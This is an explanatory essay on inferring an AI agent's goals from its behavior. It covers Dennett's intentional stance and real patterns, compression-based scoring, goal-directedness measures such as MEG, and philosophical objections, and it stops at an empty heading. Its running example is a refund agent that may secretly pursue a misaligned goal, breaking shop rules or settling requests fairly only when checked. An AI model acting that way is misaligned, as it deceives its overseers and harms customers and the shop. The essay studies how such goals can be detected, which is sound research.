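# Attributing goals to AI systems from behavior: real patterns, compression and rival interpretations

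## What it means to say that a goal is a pattern in behavior

A goal attribution is a claim that a system pursues a particular goal. People constantly make such claims about one another, and also about animals, chess programs and thermostats, to predict what they will do. Developers and users now make them about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They rely partly on these claims to decide how much to delegate to an agent.

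Suppose a shop has an agent that answers refund requests, and in 99 cases out of 100 it does what the shop and its customers want. It seems natural to say that the agent's goal is to settle requests fairly under the shop's rules. In the hundredth case, it pays a refund that the rules forbid. This may be an ordinary mistake, or it may be the only visible sign of a different goal, such as ending conversations quickly, which nearly always leads to the same action as fairness does. The other 99 cases fit both explanations. How to interpret the exception depends on what we mean when we attribute a goal to a system. On an influential view due to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we mean that there is a pattern in the system's behavior. On this view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts what it does, compactly and with tolerable errors.

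### Language models and what their developers intend

Most current agents run on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model on a huge body of text and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) describes the result as a heavily compressed version of the training text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, typically by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate well. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international expert report of that name, improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training, but performance remains uneven, and models that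 excel in complex settings still fail at counting objects. When a model goes wrong in one case out of a hundred, it may simply have lacked the ability that case required.

Nobody needs to write a goal into the parameters at either stage. Developers choose texts and rewards, and they have to infer what the trained model pursues, if it pursues anything, largely from what it does. An aligned goal is one that the developers and users intend, and a misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what they intend. For the refund agent, fair settlement would be an aligned goal, and ending conversations quickly at the expense of the rules would be a misaligned one.

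### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we predict its behavior from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We take the design stance when we ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants.

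Assuming that a chess computer wants to win makes its moves easier to predict. A position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and a predictor who makes this assumption can discard the others without knowing anything about the computer's circuits. Attributing a goal to a lectern adds no predictive power. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put, but everyone already knew that it would do nothing.

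Dennett's interpreter starts with the desires a system ought to have, and needs a special explanation before attributing a bizarre or harmful one. For people, these desires are survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. A language model comes with no such list, and the obvious substitute is the purpose its developers built it for. An interpreter who follows Dennett's method will therefore tend to conclude first that the model has the goal its developers intended, and to treat departures from it as lapses. This is reasonable with people, because we know their basic wants, but with an AI system it assumes part of what the interpreter set out to discover.

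Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, read the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the real nature of the system. Many people use it that way, but Dennett claimed more. He wrote that a system whose behavior the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective matter. Freire and colleagues want independent theoretical and empirical support before anyone credits a language model with real intentions, whereas for Dennett, having real intentions consists in the strategy's sustained success at predicting the system's behavior.

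### Dots, bars and bits

In *Real Patterns* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1991), Dennett used six small pictures he called frames to explain what sort of fact this success is. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, 900 in all. A program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to make five black bars, and then added random noise. The bars are almost perfect in the cleanest frame, but nobody can see them in the noisiest.

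Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, and this verbatim record is called the bit map. By Dennett's criterion, a frame contains a real pattern if some description of the frame takes fewer bits than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when nothing much shorter than the series will specify it. Giving the frame a short name such as "F" does not count as compression, because a general system would need a name for every possible 900-dot frame, and those names would run to 900 bits. Philosophers dispute whether compression is enough to make a pattern real, but the criterion gives "pattern" a measurable sense.

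We can calculate the savings if we treat noise as the share of dots that have flipped between black and white. The sender states the rule for the bars, which takes only a few bits (left out of the sums below), and then identifies the dots that break it. The obvious way is to list their positions. One position among 900 takes about 9.8 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 900, so listing the nine flipped dots at 1% noise takes 88 bits. Listing 92 flipped dots would take more bits than the bit map, so this method saves nothing beyond about 10% noise.

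A more efficient code describes every dot in the frame, using few bits for common outcomes and many for rare ones. If a share $p$ of the dots has flipped, it uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for each flipped dot and $\log_2(1/(1-p))$ for each of the others. (A dot can take a fraction of a bit because the code handles long runs of dots together.) At 1% noise, a flipped dot takes 6.64 bits and an unflipped one 0.0145. The nine flipped dots then take about 60 bits and the 891 unflipped dots about 13, for a total of about 73. At 25% noise, the flipped dots take 450 bits and the rest about 280, for a total of about 730. At 50%, every dot takes exactly one bit and the total is back at 900. The pattern is gone, because knowing the rule for the bars no longer shortens the description.

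| Noise | Flipped dots | Bits to list their positions | Bits with an efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

Dennett's example of a compressed description lists the exceptions to the pattern by position. This works for his cleanest frame, but for the two frames he puts at 25% noise, the list would be more than twice as long as the bit map. The bars pass his test in those two frames only because other codes are shorter than the bit map.

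The same arithmetic applies to the refund agent's record if we count each case as either a success or a failure. At one failure in a hundred, the aligned attribution compresses the record to about a twelfth of its verbatim length, so the attribution is an excellent pattern. Every 900 cases then take 73 bits, and about 60 of those encode the nine failures. Once someone knows the goal, most of what is left to learn about the record is in its residual, the behavior that the attribution fails to predict.

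Dennett extended the argument from dots to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that John Conway devised. Each cell is on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. This rule produces moving shapes, which could in principle be assembled into a chess-playing computer of perhaps ten trillion cells. Anyone who applies the rule cell by cell can predict this machine perfectly, but must compute trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who instead sees a chess player trying to give checkmate can often guess the next move unaided. Dennett noted that the guess is risky, because the program may play badly or stray debris on the grid may break the machine. In both cases, the machine fails to reach the goal of checkmate. A machine that played to prolong the game, but still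 won most of its games, would lead to a different kind of wrong prediction.

### Three attitudes to noise

Noise here means the deviations from a pattern that an interpreter tolerates without explaining. Dennett described three attitudes to it. Someone who needs an exact copy of a frame records the bars and every exception. Someone who cares only about how much noise there is records "bars with 25% noise", and so treats the two frames at 25% as the same although they differ dot by dot. Someone who ignores the noise records just the bars.

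All three have counterparts in talk about AI systems. An incident log records every failure, a reliability score gives the failure rate, and the statement that an agent "tries to help its users" leaves the failures out. Two agents that each fail once in a hundred cases get the same reliability score, even if one miscounts items at random and the other breaks the rules whenever a customer threatens to complain.

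How much noise to accept is partly a practical choice. Dennett imagined two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate more. Both can get rich. Which method suits a given predictor depends on how quickly each pattern can be spotted, how much calculation the predictor can do and, Dennett added, how dangerous errors are. A shop, for example, might reasonably accept an error rate that would be too high for a hospital. Gładziejewski notes that the balance between detail, accuracy and effort depends on the observer's aims and limits, but how accurately a description captures the data is not up to the observer.

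### How real is the pattern?

Dennett called his position "mild realism". He held that beliefs and desires are real as long as attributing them predicts behavior well. He contrasted this view with four others.

Jerry Fodor, a stronger realist than Dennett, took beliefs to be structures in the brain, written in an inner language. On his view, the pattern in behavior is the imprecise result of a precise inner process. Dennett doubted that a visible pattern needs such a source, and made a second set of frames to show why. This time he scattered black dots densely around five centers, then applied a simple filter that gave each small window in turn its majority color. Sharp-looking bars emerged although no rule had specified their edges. Bars printed by rule almost always have their edges at exactly the tenth, twentieth or thirtieth dot, while those in the second set are more often a dot off.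 Dennett thought it could be rational to ignore this difference and describe both sets as bars. That is right for someone who only wants to predict more dots of the same kind. But someone who needs to know what produced the bars, because the process might do something else under other conditions, has to look at the displaced edges, which a mild realist may dismiss as noise.

Donald Davidson agreed with Dennett that the pattern lies in behavior. He compared two correct interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett replied that two interpretations could work equally well overall and still make different predictions.

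Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the eyes of its beholders. Dennett replied with the example of astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. Although people have grown rich by selling those patterns to others, no one has done so by betting on them.

Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that people would stop talking about beliefs and desires. Dennett considered this a hunch, and remarked that a description scarcely shorter than the bit map would win few people over. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, finds that reply uncharitable because Churchland wanted a complete account without gaps. By that standard, noise is a defect even if tolerating it saves a lot of effort. Champagne still sides with Dennett, arguing that every science compresses, as when Newton's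 laws replace endless tables of planetary positions. Language models are a concrete case of this disagreement. Their developers can read every parameter, which is about as close to a bit map as one could get, and they still find it useful to talk about goals.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Two people might study the refund agent's record and attribute different goals to it, one fair settlement and the other quick endings. If a further test or a look inside the model would show which of them is right, then the record underdetermines the goal, meaning that there is a fact about the goal but the available evidence doesn't settle it. If no fact, known or unknown, would settle the question, then the goal is indeterminate between the two. Dennett drew this distinction in *True Believers* when he discussed people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. He held that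 in these cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has, and that when and why this happens is itself an objective matter. A strong realist would say instead that the person has a particular set of beliefs that the interpreter can't make out.

An investigator facing underdetermination has reason to gather a new kind of evidence, but under indeterminacy no evidence will decide between the two attributions, and the choice has to rest on other grounds, such as how much harm a wrong prediction would do. The behavior already recorded looks the same in both cases, so it is safer to assume underdetermination until someone has run the tests that could tell the two goals apart.

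Simple systems are the easiest to reinterpret. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's mechanism could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and that little in the device ties its "beliefs" to heat. Fewer interpretations fit a system as it gains more ways of sensing and acting, and Dennett thought the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations was practically negligible for human beings. A language model behaves in far more varied ways than a thermostat, but Freire and colleagues stress that it learns about the world by predicting text and not through bodily action or social life. Dennett's confidence about human beings therefore does not extend to language models without further argument.

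## How to score a goal attribution by compression

Compression gives people who attribute different goals to the same system a common scale for comparing their claims, because the claim that shortens the system's record more has captured more of the pattern in it. But a phrase such as "it wants the cheese" has no length in bits and predicts no particular movement. To score it, an interpreter has to choose four things. The first is the data, such as the direction in which a mouse sets off in each trial of an experiment. The second is a language for stating goals, which makes some goals shorter to write than others. The third is a model of how the system acts on a goal, such as taking the shortest route to it. The fourth is a noise term, which specifies how often and in what way the system departs from that route.

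### The two-part code

With these choices made, a hypothesis $H$ about the system has a total description length of

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to state the data $D$ with its help. The minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total.

Gładziejewski illustrates the principle with the string 0110111001101110. To keep the sums simple, he counts one bit per error and ignores the instruction to repeat. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits and makes ten errors, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and makes two errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16 bits, so the second description is the best of the three. A better one, "repeat 01101110 twice", was not among them. It takes 8 bits and makes no errors. Scoring ranks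 only the hypotheses that someone has proposed, so a misaligned goal that nobody has thought of cannot come out best, however well it would fit. No algorithm can find the shortest description of an arbitrary record, so investigators cannot solve this problem by searching every possible description and instead work with a limited class of hypotheses.

Choosing the hypothesis with the shortest total is equivalent to a form of Bayesian inference. A hypothesis that takes $L(H)$ bits to state has a prior probability of $2^{-L(H)}$, by the same $\log_2(1/p)$ rule used for Dennett's dots. By Bayes' rule, its probability after seeing the data is proportional to $P(H)\,P(D \mid H)$. The negative logarithm of this product is the sum above, so the hypothesis with the shortest total is the most probable one. An interpreter who picks a language for describing goals therefore also picks a prior over them.

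### A mouse in a corridor

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor in each of 20 trials. The cheese is at the right end in 14 trials and at the left end in six. The mouse goes toward the cheese in 18 trials, and in the other two it goes right when the cheese is on the left. "Seeks the cheese" therefore makes two errors. "Always goes right" makes four, one for each trial in which the mouse goes left.

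We don't know the mouse's error rate in advance, so we can treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them. The probability of a particular record with $k$ errors in $n$ trials is then $1/[(n+1)\binom{n}{k}]$, which is 1 in 3,990 for two errors and 1 in 101,745 for four. Suppose also that the language takes one bit to state "moves at random" and two bits for either of the other hypotheses.

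| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits for the data | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | 2 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 95.5% |
| Always goes right | 2 | 16.6 | 18.6 | 3.7% |
| Moves at random | 1 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 0.7% |

The cheese hypothesis wins comfortably, but both of its errors occurred when the cheese was on the left. An interpreter could add that the mouse tends to go right, and estimate separate error rates for the two sides. The data then take 10.6 bits to encode, so the longer hypothesis wins only if the addition takes less than about 1.3 bits to state. With 200 trials in the same proportions, the addition would save 33 bits. In a short record, a real second tendency can take more bits to state than it saves, and under the minimum description length principle we then treat it as noise.

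### Why the goal itself has to cost something

Without the term $L(H)$, any consistent behavior would count as perfect pursuit of some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved a version of this claim in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They represent an attribution as an imagined environment, which stands for what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings. The environment includes a signal for success, which stands for what the system supposedly wants. An attribution is permissible if no other behavior would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

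McGregor and colleagues found that for every deterministic system, one that always responds the same way to the same history, there is an environment in which its behavior is the only optimal one. Their proof uses an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. Usually many other attributions are also permissible, some of them very different, and the authors acknowledge that their purely mathematical framework has no way to rank them. A two-part code does rank them, and under it the goal "do exactly this" compresses nothing, because stating that goal takes about as many bits as copying out the behavior.

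### Goal or mechanism

Scoring a goal attribution also requires comparing it with descriptions that mention no goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared describing a system as a "device", which maps inputs directly to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which chooses outputs to achieve a goal. They gave each kind of description a prior probability of one half, calculated how probable each made the observed behavior, and applied Bayes' rule.

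They tested the method on an object moving through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device hypotheses predicted its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Under the agent hypotheses, it headed for one of the balloons, taking a best move with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$. The table gives the code length of several paths under each description, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Shorter is better.

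| What the object did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the 66-step path, the agent description is shorter than the device description, although the object took 30 more steps than it needed. The noise term accounts for the detour, and would do so even if the detour had served a purpose outside the four goals. The result for the switching path depends on the model of action, in which Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally. With a fixed goal, the agent description would have been 92.1 nats long, which is longer than the device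 description. For the random path, the method gave a 92% probability that the object was a device. But a description based on pure chance would have been only 138.6 nats long (100 times the natural logarithm of 4). That is shorter than both the agent and device descriptions, but pure chance was not a candidate.

### How much a goal improves on chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, used chance as the baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a causal model of which variables influence which. The investigator identifies the system's decisions and proposes a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number for how well it satisfies the supposed goal. Something that pursues $U$ may do so well or badly. For each average utility that the system could attain, the investigator therefore constructs the most random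 policy, or rule for choosing actions, that attains it. Such a policy assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. The score comes from whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Pi_U$ is the set of constructed policies, $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For a single decision, the constructed policies choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. When $\beta$ is positive, errors that lose more utility are less likely, whereas Orseau and colleagues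 treated all wrong moves as equally likely.

A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats per decision, and one that always does so scores 0.69 nats, or one bit. MEG is therefore the reduction in $L(D \mid H)$ compared with guessing at random. It omits $L(H)$. To avoid trivial goals, the investigator can define utility over variables other than the system's own actions. Every deterministic system could get the maximum score if utility were defined over its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little insight in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would distinguish this mouse from the one that always goes toward the cheese, and anyone using MEG to judge alignment would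 need that version.

Their experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns in which the agent has to reach a goal at the end of a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. As they replaced more of the optimal moves with random ones, the score fell to nearly zero. When they extended the goal region from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach. They then used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behavior in the four-square version, and found one that scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the true reward did. The two goals would lead to different behavior if someone blocked those squares.

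MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system that can influence a final target only through some intermediate variables scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. An agent that pursues money only to buy medicine could therefore score at least as high for money as for medicine. They warn that a score describes behavior only in the circumstances measured, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the environment.

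### Measures applied to language models

It's hard to list the possible goals of a language model or to calculate the optimal action for each. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid this by asking whether a policy looks like the product of optimization for any goal at all. In one version of their measure, they compare two ways of generating a policy $\pi$. One draws a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the other draws a policy at random. The score is the ratio

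$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward, then optimize})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}.$$

The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits saved by coding the policy as a product of optimization. Since the ratio is difficult to calculate directly, the researchers trained classifiers to estimate it. They used 10,000 decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, solving half of them and assigning random policies to the rest. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose to stay in the same state, since optimized policies tended not to.

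For language models, Xu and Rivera instead compared versions of LLaMA-2-7B, an older and fairly small model from Meta, that they had trained differently. They trained every version on math problems, but scored its predictions on either one random token (a piece of text), ten tokens or every token in each sequence. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell the versions apart even on a different set of math problems, which shows that it can detect how densely tokens were scored during training. This is much weaker evidence about goals, since every version learned to predict the same kind of text.

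*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure, published by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2025, that tries to distinguish being unable to achieve a goal from not pursuing it. The investigator measures the model's task-relevant abilities separately, works out the best result they would allow, and compares the model's actual performance with that result. Everitt's group found that goal-directedness in this sense differed measurably from performance and was consistent across tasks.

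Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, move through text mazes one step at a time. Its moves became less optimal in larger mazes and those with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key, when perhaps half would have done so by chance. The claim that the model seeks the goal square therefore compresses this record very well, but most of the moves it fails to predict are moves toward the key.

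### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that all of these scores measure only how well a formal model fits the system, not an objective property of the system. They begin with the problem of how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, only its protein, or an end to its hunger. They see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition.

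A two-part code gives a partial answer. The extra condition takes some bits to state, so it is worth including if it saves more bits than that in describing the data. If every piece of cheese the mouse has met contained protein, the condition saves nothing and the simpler goal scores better. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't show which goal the mouse has. For an AI system, the default favors "settles requests fairly" over "settles requests fairly unless nobody is checking" as long as the record contains only checked requests. Someone could collect the missing evidence, so granularity by itself shows that the data underdetermine the goal, not that the goal depends on the observer.

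Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the result can depend on the formal model. If the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, moving randomly can't be distinguished from pursuing the black hole. MEG is zero in this case, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret a zero score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that the system has none, so on their interpretation the example is a weak objection to MEG.

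The objection from interacting agents is harder to answer. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it. It may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. Each mouse's behavior depends on what it expects of the other, and exact calculation becomes infeasible as the number of options grows. An investigator who treats the other mouse as part of the environment can mistake a strategic response for noise. This problem matters for agents that deal with people. But a quantity can have a definite value even when it is too hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves caution that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

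They doubt that looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given a network's raw weights could not identify which task it had learned. They concede that the classifiers may have been inadequate, and the networks were far simpler than a language model. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if investigators state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

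### Relative or arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agency in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame, a set of prior commitments about where the system ends, what causes its actions, which goals count as meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could count as pursuing that temperature. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical and they give no formal proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

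But a quantity can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed differs according to whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but anyone who knows how the two are moving can convert one figure into the other. Something similar, though weaker, holds for description languages. Let $K_A(x)$ be the length of the shortest description of a record $x$ in language $A$, and $K_B(x)$ its length in language $B$. If both languages can express any computation, then

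$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$. This is the invariance theorem. It holds because a user of $A$ can always write out the interpreter once and then use the description in $B$. The constant $c$ depends on the two languages but not on the record, so it becomes negligible as the record grows.

The mouse example shows why the length of the record matters. Suppose a second interpreter has no word for cheese and needs ten bits to state the cheese hypothesis, where the first needed two. After 20 trials, the cheese hypothesis totals 22.0 bits in the second interpreter's language, and "always goes right" wins with 18.6. After 200 trials in the same proportions, the cheese hypothesis wins in both languages, with 108 bits against 150 in the second.

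An interpreter between two general languages could easily take thousands of bits, whereas 900 cases from the refund agent compress to about 73 bits. For records of that size, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the same goal will score best in two reasonable languages. It also doesn't address the choice of data. If the record shows which refunds the agent paid but not how long each conversation lasted, it is unlikely to provide much evidence for the goal of ending conversations quickly, whichever language is used.

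Orseau and colleagues also derive from the theorem a limit on how far the agent description can beat the best device description. A device description can contain a general program for finding the best way to reach a goal, so the agent description's advantage is at most the length of that program. They mention an alternative prior that also counts computing time, which greatly weakens this limit. Counting computing time also favors the goal attribution for Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life.

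When comparing rival goals, the length of the record matters less than how often the goals predict different actions. Suppose a refund agent's goal could be either to settle requests fairly or to end conversations quickly, and the first is 30 bits shorter in the developers' language. Suppose also that the two goals predict different actions in one request out of a hundred, and that the quick-ending goal predicts correctly each time. If both hypotheses allow for 1% errors, each of these requests favors the misaligned goal by about 6.6 bits, so it needs five of them, or roughly 500 requests in total, to overcome the 30-bit difference. If the two goals never predict different actions, the difference stays at 30 bits however long the record is.

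## Whether every pattern that compresses behavior is real

Dennett counted a pattern as real if describing the data with its help takes fewer bits than copying them out. Some very strange goals pass this test. Suppose the refund agent has handled 900 requests, paying some and refusing the rest, and that fair settlement correctly predicts all but nine of these decisions. The goal "settle the first 900 requests fairly and refuse every later one" makes the same nine errors. If its extra clause takes 20 bits to state, describing the decisions takes 93 bits with this cutoff goal and 73 with fair settlement, plus the bits needed to state fair settlement in both cases. Both descriptions are far shorter than the 900-bit copy. The cutoff goal is a gerrymandered pattern, meaning that its boundary follows no division that matters to anything else.

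The cutoff goal can pass Dennett's test even after it stops predicting the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent carries on as before for another 900 requests, half of which deserve a refund. The goal predicts these new decisions no better than chance, so it is now wrong about roughly 25% of all 1,800. An efficient code still describes all the decisions in about 1,475 bits, so the goal passes. A two-part code ranks the cutoff goal below fair settlement, but a pattern can rank low and still be real.

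### McAllister's argument that all patterns are real

The philosopher James McAllister argues in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?* (2009) that no test can separate real patterns from unreal ones. His argument starts from the fact that any data set equals any pattern of the same length plus a remainder. The series 3, 1, 4, 1 equals 2, 2, 2, 2 plus 1, −1, 2, −1, but it also equals 0, 5, 0, 5 plus 3, −4, 4, −4. McAllister calls the remainder noise, however large it is. One of Dennett's 900-dot frames can be split into pattern and noise in $2^{900}$ ways, one for every picture the dots can form, and numerical data can be split in infinitely many ways.

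In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that neither the size of the noise nor any order within it counts against a pattern. He uses the height of the sea as an example. Earth's rotation makes the surface about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven gravity makes it some 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents, wind and other local causes make it about 20 centimeters higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. An oceanographer who studies those 20 centimeters treats kilometers of variation as noise, and that noise has patterns of its own, but nobody concludes that the 20-centimeter difference is unreal. A rule that real patterns must leave less than 10% noise would be only a convention. A rule that favored the pattern with the least noise would always select a complete copy of the data, which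 leaves no noise.

McAllister then reasons that because the world produces the whole of every measurement, something in the world must produce each component of it. On this view, every pattern is evidence of some structure in the world, and if any pattern is real, all of them are. In 2009 he added that different patterns are evidence of different structures, and concluded that the world contains all possible structures. In the 2026 chapter he describes this last step as a hunch that goes beyond his main argument.

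Anyone who disagrees has to say how real patterns differ from the rest. McAllister requires that the answer not assume which structures the world contains or depend on anyone's interests or conventions. He thinks prediction fails as a criterion. The rise in the cutoff goal's error rate from 1% to 25% shows how much noise the goal leaves in the longer record, but on his view it doesn't show that the goal is unreal.

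He also rejects compression as a test of whether a pattern is real. Suppose some structure in an experiment produces the pattern that best compresses the data, while another pattern, Q, has no cause. Someone could change everything else that affects the measurements so that Q best compresses the new data, even though the original structure still contributes its own pattern. Compression would then pick out the pattern without a cause. But whoever changes the other influences to make Q fit best has given Q a cause.

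McAllister's argument is weakest where it moves from the whole to its parts. A shop that takes $100 in a day can record the sum as $1,000 minus $900, but no customers brought in $1,000. The customers caused the total, and the split exists only in the bookkeeping. The oceanographers' patterns are different, because each depends on something that could change separately. If Earth stopped rotating, the bulge at the equator would disappear, but uneven gravity would still raise and lower the sea elsewhere. McAllister anticipates the complaint that an arbitrary pattern has no separate cause, but he assumes what he needs to show when he answers that the pattern itself is the evidence for one.

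Despite this objection, he is right that noise has causes and that the noise in one investigation can be the data in another. Astronomers who recorded the spectra of stars ignored the lines that ozone in the atmosphere had added. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century. The refund agent's nine failures also have causes, whether or not they amount to a goal.

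### Whether empirical data compress at all

McAllister had raised a different objection in 2003, when he argued that nobody can compress empirical data because influences that follow no pattern help determine every data point. If so, Dennett's test would find no real patterns in any measurements. Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005 that empirical data sets can be compressed, and that the theory that compresses them best is also the most probable. McAllister answered them in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005).

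In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez see a tension between his claim and everyday software that compresses photographs and sound recordings and then restores them exactly. Dennett's frames can also still be compressed when a quarter of their dots have flipped, so some irregularity is harmless.

The reply shows that compression objectively distinguishes some patterns from others, though it doesn't defeat McAllister's later argument, which works whether or not data compress. Almost all of the $2^{900}$ possible pictures disagree with a given frame at about half its dots, so describing the frame as one of them plus corrections saves nothing. The cutoff goal does compress behavior, so excluding it takes a stricter criterion than Dennett's.

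### Patterns that prediction cannot do without

James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to limit the number of real patterns, and to stop their reality from depending on how much noise an observer tolerates. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), they required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning it supports calculations about unobserved cases. They also required that no simpler real pattern make it redundant. They measured simplicity by logical depth, the number of steps that the shortest program for a pattern takes to produce it.

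The cutoff goal fails the projectibility requirement once the agent pays deserved refunds after request 900. Before then, the two goals make identical predictions. The redundancy clause doesn't help during this period, because it excludes a pattern only if a simpler one reproduces all the data, and fair settlement leaves nine decisions unexplained.

Suñé and Martínez exposed this gap with an artificial data set. They joined three random strings of 200 megabytes each and repeated the result, which made 1,200 megabytes that compress to about 600. Someone who has one of the three strings needs only about 400 more megabytes to reproduce everything. If we add 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to that string, the padded version helps exactly as much as the original, so it is redundant. But Ladyman and Ross's definition counts it as real, because it is 400 megabytes long and nothing shorter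 than about 600 can reproduce the whole data set. The cutoff clause is the same kind of padding as these random digits.

McAllister, by contrast, reads the definition as allowing at most one real pattern in any data set, and objects that Ladyman and Ross give no reason why only one should correspond to a structure in the world. Suñé and Martínez restate the definition in terms of program length and find that it admits far too many patterns. On either reading, the definition doesn't separate the patterns that Ladyman and Ross wanted to keep from the redundant ones.

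### A test for redundant patterns

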